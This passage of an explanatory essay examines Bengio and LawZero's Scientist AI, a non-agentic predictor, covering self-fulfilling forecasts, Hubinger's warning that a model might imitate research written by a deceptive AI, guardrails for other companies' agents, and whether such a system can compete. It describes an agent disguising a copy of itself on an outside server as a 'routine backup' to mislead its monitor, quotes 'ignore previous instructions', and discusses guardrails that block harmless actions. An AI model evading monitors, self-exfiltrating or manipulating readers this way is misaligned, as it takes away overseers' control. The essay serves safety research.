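where Q is the predictor's estimate and do() marks the intervention. In the example, 2%, 80% and 90% all satisfy it. The scaffold picks one according to explicit criteria that outsiders can audit, such as a preference for the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If no answer satisfies the equation, it can release the one that comes closest.

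This moves the choice out of the neural network, where nobody could inspect it, but someone still has to make it. The scaffold would presumably release the 90% answer if the harm in question were employees losing their savings, and it might release the 2% answer if the company were developing something dangerous. Either way, ordinary code determines whether the company survives. Bengio and colleagues accept this because they want any agency in the system to be explicit. The auditors would need to be careful, though, because a criterion that sounds neutral, such as releasing the most confident self-consistent answer, would select 2% every time.

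### Reporting a range

Heitzig would take the choice away from the scaffold too, by having the oracle report a set of probabilities that a fixed rule determines. Readers of a set may settle on any part of it and act on that part. Heitzig therefore requires that every such reading lead to a probability inside the set, and that the set contain nothing else. In symbols, the reported set C must satisfy

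C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where f(C′) is the chance of success if people act on C′. The empty set is one of the possible readings and stands for no answer at all, so the 40% baseline always belongs to C. Many sets may meet the requirement, but a theorem of lattice theory guarantees that one of them lies inside all the others. The oracle has to report that one.

The result is simplest if the report must be an interval. The smallest interval then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent answer that repeated forecasts would reach starting from that baseline, which is 2% to 40% for the start-up. This holds if the investors' reaction changes smoothly, a higher announcement never lowers the chance of success, and a range never provokes a reaction outside those its individual values would provoke. Heitzig also proposes an even-handed variant, which must include the baseline and every self-consistent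 single answer. Under the same assumptions, this interval runs from 2% to 90%.

Heitzig's own example has self-consistent answers at 10%, 80% and 90%, and the same 40% baseline. Wide ranges unsettle the founder in this example, which violates the last assumption. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest set covers roughly 10% to 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. The even-handed variant covers 10% to 90%.

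Heitzig leaves open which variant is better, and both have drawbacks. From a range of 2% to 90%, the founder correctly learns that nearly everything depends on her investors, but she may have known that already. The narrower range depends heavily on the baseline, which the predictor has to estimate. With a baseline of 79%, the range would be 2% to 79%, and with a baseline of 81%, it would be 81% to 90%. A small bias in one estimate could therefore reverse the message, even though the rule gives the predictor no choice about what to report. The predictor must also estimate how people would react to reports it never makes, and those estimates can never be checked against outcomes.

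A set may be more useful to the guardrail than to the founder. The guardrail could compare the highest probability of harm in the set with its threshold and then release an answer, withhold it or defer the decision.

### Asking for research that people are unlikely to write

A question can be dangerous even if the answer has no effect on what it describes. Hubinger and colleagues consider a user who asks a language model to predict a useful document that doesn't exist yet, such as a paper from next year that solves AI alignment. To predict the text well, the model has to work out who probably wrote it. An exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer in 2022. Similarly, the better the research the user asks for, the more likely the model is to attribute it to an AI. That AI might be misaligned and might have written the paper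 to manipulate its readers.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose the model puts the chance that people solve alignment within a year at 1 in 10,000. It puts the chance that a deceptive AI already exists in secret at 1 in 1,000, and expects such an AI to publish a fake solution half the time. If a solution appears, the probability that the AI wrote it is

0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.0001) ≈ 83%.

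The model's imitation of such a paper can be harmful even if the model isn't superintelligent and its training data contains no examples of a misaligned superintelligence. The model only has to account for the possibility of one.

Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies and find limits to each. The user could specify that a disaster has destroyed the world's chip factories, so that nobody could have built a powerful AI in the meantime. But a deceptive AI might already exist and have faked the reports of the disaster. Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model would then predict only human authors, but an AI could manipulate people into writing text that served its goals. A user could also divide the research into small tasks that people might plausibly finish and run many predictions in parallel. But each prediction adds risk, and feeding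 the results back in would increase it further, because a year's research that appears overnight is even less likely to be human work.

The most dependable remedy is to ask for a more modest advance. If people had a 50% chance of making such an advance within the year, and the AI were as likely to publish it as to publish a fake solution, the probability that the AI wrote it would be only about 0.1%. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that careful questions could safely obtain, at best, what some conceivable group of people could have produced.

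Much of the difficulty arises because a language model's user can specify only what somebody would observe, such as a news report that no powerful AI exists. LawZero's distinction between facts and claims could help, if the predictor learns it properly. The user could then state as a fact that no such AI exists, or skip the imaginary paper and ask how likely a particular alignment method is to work. The danger would return if the user asked what next year's best paper will contain, because that question is about what its author will write, whoever that turns out to be.

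## Using the answers without building an agent

Even a safe question produces an answer that people or software will use. People may read it and decide for themselves what to do. Software may use it to block another AI's actions, or may ask the predictor which action best achieves a goal and then take that action. Each of these uses leaves more of the decision to machines than the one before, so the whole system could behave like an agent even if the predictor inside it has no goals.

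### When people act on the advice

In the 2025 forum discussion of the paper by Bengio and colleagues, one participant argued that Scientist AI would be an agent if people planned to act on its advice in any way, including by running the experiments it suggested. Another replied that powerful agents are worrying because training selects their outputs to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. To do that, an agent has to adjust its outputs to how people will respond, while an oracle's answers depend on what is true, regardless of what the reader does next.

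Imagine two truck drivers who ask an AI whether an old bridge will hold. One always follows the AI's advice and the other always does the opposite. An agent that wanted both trucks on the bridge would tell the obedient driver that the bridge will hold and the contrary driver that it won't. An oracle would give both drivers the same probability that the bridge will hold.

This reply assumes that developers have built such an oracle, and sets self-fulfilling predictions aside. It also works better for questions about bridges than about plans. The true answer to "Which code would make this robot finish the job fastest?" is code that qualifies only because of its effects. An honest oracle wouldn't adjust that answer to manipulate the reader, but a reader who installed the code would get all of its effects, including ones nobody had asked about.

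Near the end of the thread, a participant raised the robot case and asked whether an oracle trained only for truth could still push the world toward particular outcomes when people used it so directly. The participants didn't settle the question. The oracle's defender agreed that people could get more agency out of it by asking for plans or connecting it to the world in a feedback loop. They thought a loop could be as dangerous as long-term reinforcement learning and a plan much less dangerous, but didn't explain why. Another participant was less sure about plans.

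The chess classifier from the same discussion shows that each side is partly right. When a few lines of code play its highest-rated move, the complete program pursues a win and can beat strong players. But the network doesn't adjust its ratings to how they are used. If the code played the lowest-rated move instead, the network would give the same ratings and the program would lose badly.

Another critic worried that if someone asked Scientist AI how to cure cancer, its answer might include building an AI agent to do the work. The predictor wouldn't write the plan, since it only assigns probabilities, but a person or another program could submit one. If the plan had a 70% chance of working, an honest predictor would assign it 70%. The danger would show up only if somebody asked a separate question about harm.

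### Checking another AI's actions

LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail for other companies' agents, such as Claude and Gemini. The guardrail would check each action an agent proposes for harm, in the same way as it checks an answer. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* (2026), Bengio also proposed screening the agents' inputs. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

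Companies already use AI to monitor their agents. In an April 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio argued that these monitors are either too weak or hard to trust. A smarter agent may find a loophole in a small network trained to recognize harm. A full-sized language model may be clever enough to keep up with the agent, but it is usually an agent too, and Bengio compared it to a corruptible prison guard.

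Checking an agent is harder than checking a single answer. *AI Safety* (2026), which treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger set of safety controls, gives the example of an agent that proposes deploying a software patch. If the guardrail stops an agent halfway through updating a hospital's computers, the hospital may be left without a working system. Bengio and colleagues (2026) assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but they write that for agents, designers would need to specify a cautious fallback action.

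Small risks also accumulate. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of causing a disaster, the total chance is about 9.5%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the whole deployment a risk budget that each action draws on, but they leave the details to future work.

A more basic objection is that an agent smarter than the predictor could mislead it about the purpose of an action. An agent copying itself to an outside server might call the transfer a routine backup. Scientist AI's rewriting stage would record only that the agent had called it a backup, and the predictor would then weigh other explanations, as it did for the battery maker's press release. This defense is partial, because a predictor weaker than the agent might never think of the right explanation. Bengio and colleagues expect the same defense to help against instructions hidden in text, such as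 "ignore previous instructions".

Bengio acknowledged in the 80,000 Hours interview that a much less intelligent guardrail could be outwitted, and gave three replies:

- Predicting harm is a specialized task, so the guardrail should need less computing power than the agent.
- The predictor would estimate how far to trust each of its answers, and the guardrail would reject actions when that estimate was low.
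- Developers could train the agent and the guardrail together, as one network answering different questions, so that the agent never learned to exploit the guardrail's mistakes.

Of his replies, Bengio relied most on joint training, and he called the case of a fully adversarial agent "hopeless" because no guardrail is perfect. But LawZero doesn't train Claude or Gemini, so joint training can't protect the guardrail in its first planned use. The other replies are weaker. A guardrail for an agent that designs proteins has to know a lot of biology, so its task is less specialized than it sounds. And an agent looking for loopholes would do best to choose actions that the guardrail is confidently wrong about. An independently built monitor might still catch actions that a copy of the agent would let through, even if the monitor were less intelligent.

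LawZero does not appear to have published a test of the guardrail. Its research page includes a paper on an experiment with existing language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers switched off some of a model's internal activations, or added random noise to them, while it read a particular sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers use similar disturbances in training, the result suggests that a model might be able to notice when it is being trained. It gives little evidence about whether a predictor would recognize a harmful action.

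### Letting code choose the action

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a bad actor might turn Scientist AI into an agent. That April, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) also presented non-agentic AI as a possible route to safe agents. A year later, the plan was to follow the guardrail with an agentic Scientist AI. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, wrote that until recently the biggest practical objection to the proposal was that the world wants agents and Scientist AI isn't one.

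Bengio explained that an honest predictor can be turned into a policy, a rule that chooses an action for each situation. For example, an agent for cutting a warehouse's electricity bill could be a program that lists possible plans and asks the predictor how likely each is to lower the bill and how likely it is to hurt someone. The program discards the risky plans, carries out the one most likely to succeed, and includes the result in its next round of questions.

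Choosing the best-looking plan creates a problem that the predictor doesn't have on its own. Suppose there are 100 plans, each with a 50% chance of success, and the predictor's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best-looking plan will appear to have about a 62% chance of success, or about 69% if there are 10,000 plans. This happens because the program picks the plan that the predictor overestimates most, even though the predictor isn't biased toward any plan.

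The same thing can happen with estimates of harm. If all 100 plans are dangerous and the guardrail has a 2% chance of wrongly clearing each one, the probability that at least one gets through is about 87%, again assuming independent errors. A program that keeps proposing plans until one passes will probably get a dangerous plan through, even if nobody designed it to deceive the guardrail.

Bengio's answer is to train the policy not to optimize hard where the guardrail is uncertain. A program could, for example, rank plans by the low end of the predictor's range. It would then choose a plan rated 58%, give or take 2 points, over one rated 62%, give or take 15. This helps if the ranges are accurate. If some are too narrow, the program will tend to pick those plans instead.

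Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), describes systems trained by reinforcement learning as searching, approximately, for the actions most likely to achieve their goals, and notes that larger models trained for longer search better. A program that ranks plans by the predictor's estimates does a similar search, but auditors can read its goal and limit how many plans it tries, which they can't easily do with a search inside a neural network. More computing power should make the predictor's errors smaller, but it also lets the program try more plans, which gives it more chances to pick one that the predictor overrates. Nobody has shown which effect would be stronger.

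In the interview, Bengio said that similar mathematics would give the agent the same kind of guarantee as the predictor, an extremely small chance of achieving any harmful goal that would be hard to achieve by luck. The bound published that July covers only the predictor, and Bengio and colleagues list safety cases for agents built on top of it as future work. They also warn that training the predictor itself on the results of its actions would bring back the pressure they want to exclude.

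### Whether a non-agentic system can compete

A safe predictor would do little good if everybody used something else. One critic of the 2025 paper pointed out that earlier oracle proposals had achieved little, partly because people saw more money and power in agents. The critic doubted that governments or large companies would settle for a non-agentic system, and noted that Scientist AI would offer little protection against someone who deliberately released a dangerous agent. Bengio accepts the last point, since somebody could remove the guardrail, so he also wants international agreements on how countries develop and use advanced AI.

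Another objection is that a system can't learn what causes what without acting. Suppose hospital records show that patients who took a drug died more often than those who didn't. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may have given it to the sickest patients. More records of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, but a trial that assigns the drug at random can. The critic who made this argument concluded that an AI that only reads will fall behind one that experiments.

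A commenter replied that a reader can start from good assumptions, for example, that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The critic answered that the first assumption doesn't help much, and that an AI relying on the second would be indexing human knowledge rather than doing science.

Bengio's reply to a similar question is stronger. The predictor can learn from records of what other people and machines did and what happened next, so it can use the results of the drug trial without running it. It can also work out which new experiment would be most informative. If two theories are equally likely, and one gives a 90% chance of a positive result while the other gives 10%, the experiment yields about 0.53 bits of information on average, out of the one bit needed to decide between them. If both theories predict the same result, the experiment yields no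 information about which is right. People could run the most informative experiment, or an agent could run it behind a guardrail.

This answers the claim that a predictor can't learn causes at all, but the predictor would still learn them more slowly than an agent. When nobody has run the relevant experiment, it has to wait until someone does, then receive the results along with a question or through further training. The 2026 paper allows the scaffold to search databases, run simulations and execute code, provided that this improves the current answer and doesn't train the predictor to steer the world. An agent built this way could close some of the gap, but it would bring the risks that come with choosing actions.

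Less agentic training may also need more computing power to reach the same ability, as the forum discussion suggested. Bengio expects training to cost a similar amount, because Scientist AI would use the same kinds of networks and training techniques as current models and change only the objective and the data format. But running an equally capable guardrail alongside an agent would roughly double the computing cost, and Bengio said LawZero couldn't afford to train a competitive agentic version by itself.

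Another drawback of a cautious guardrail is that it would block some harmless actions. Bengio said that if the predictor failed to generalize to subjects with few established facts, it would give uncertain answers, which he prefers to false confidence. But when the guardrail is uncertain about harm, it blocks the action. If it wrongly blocked 1% of an agent's harmless actions, the agent would finish only about 13% of 200-step tasks without interruption. Customers might then raise the threshold or switch the guardrail off.

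Bengio argues that honesty need not make an AI less capable and might make it more so. The system would have to break its reasoning into statements that it can check against one another, whereas a language model's written reasoning may only look convincing. It would also learn causes, which stay the same when circumstances change. A model that learned only that umbrellas and wet streets go together might wrongly expect umbrellas on a street that somebody just hosed down. Wiblin was skeptical, because if the approach made AI more capable, companies would presumably be investing more in it. Bengio replied that companies didn't yet understand it, partly because he hadn't published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small changes to their current methods.

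The mathematics has been public since July 2026, but it doesn't show how capable a trained system would be. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described two experiments that would test this. In the first, LawZero would train a model with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. The second would continue training an existing model, as the 2026 paper also suggests, but this would give up the mathematical guarantee. Critics worry that even good results might come too late, since leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match.

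Measuring how Scientist AI training affects capability has already proved difficult. LawZero found that most of the models it tried with open weights (parameters anyone can download) did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on anything. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. A drop in scores after Scientist AI training might therefore reflect the loss of that fit rather than a loss of ability.
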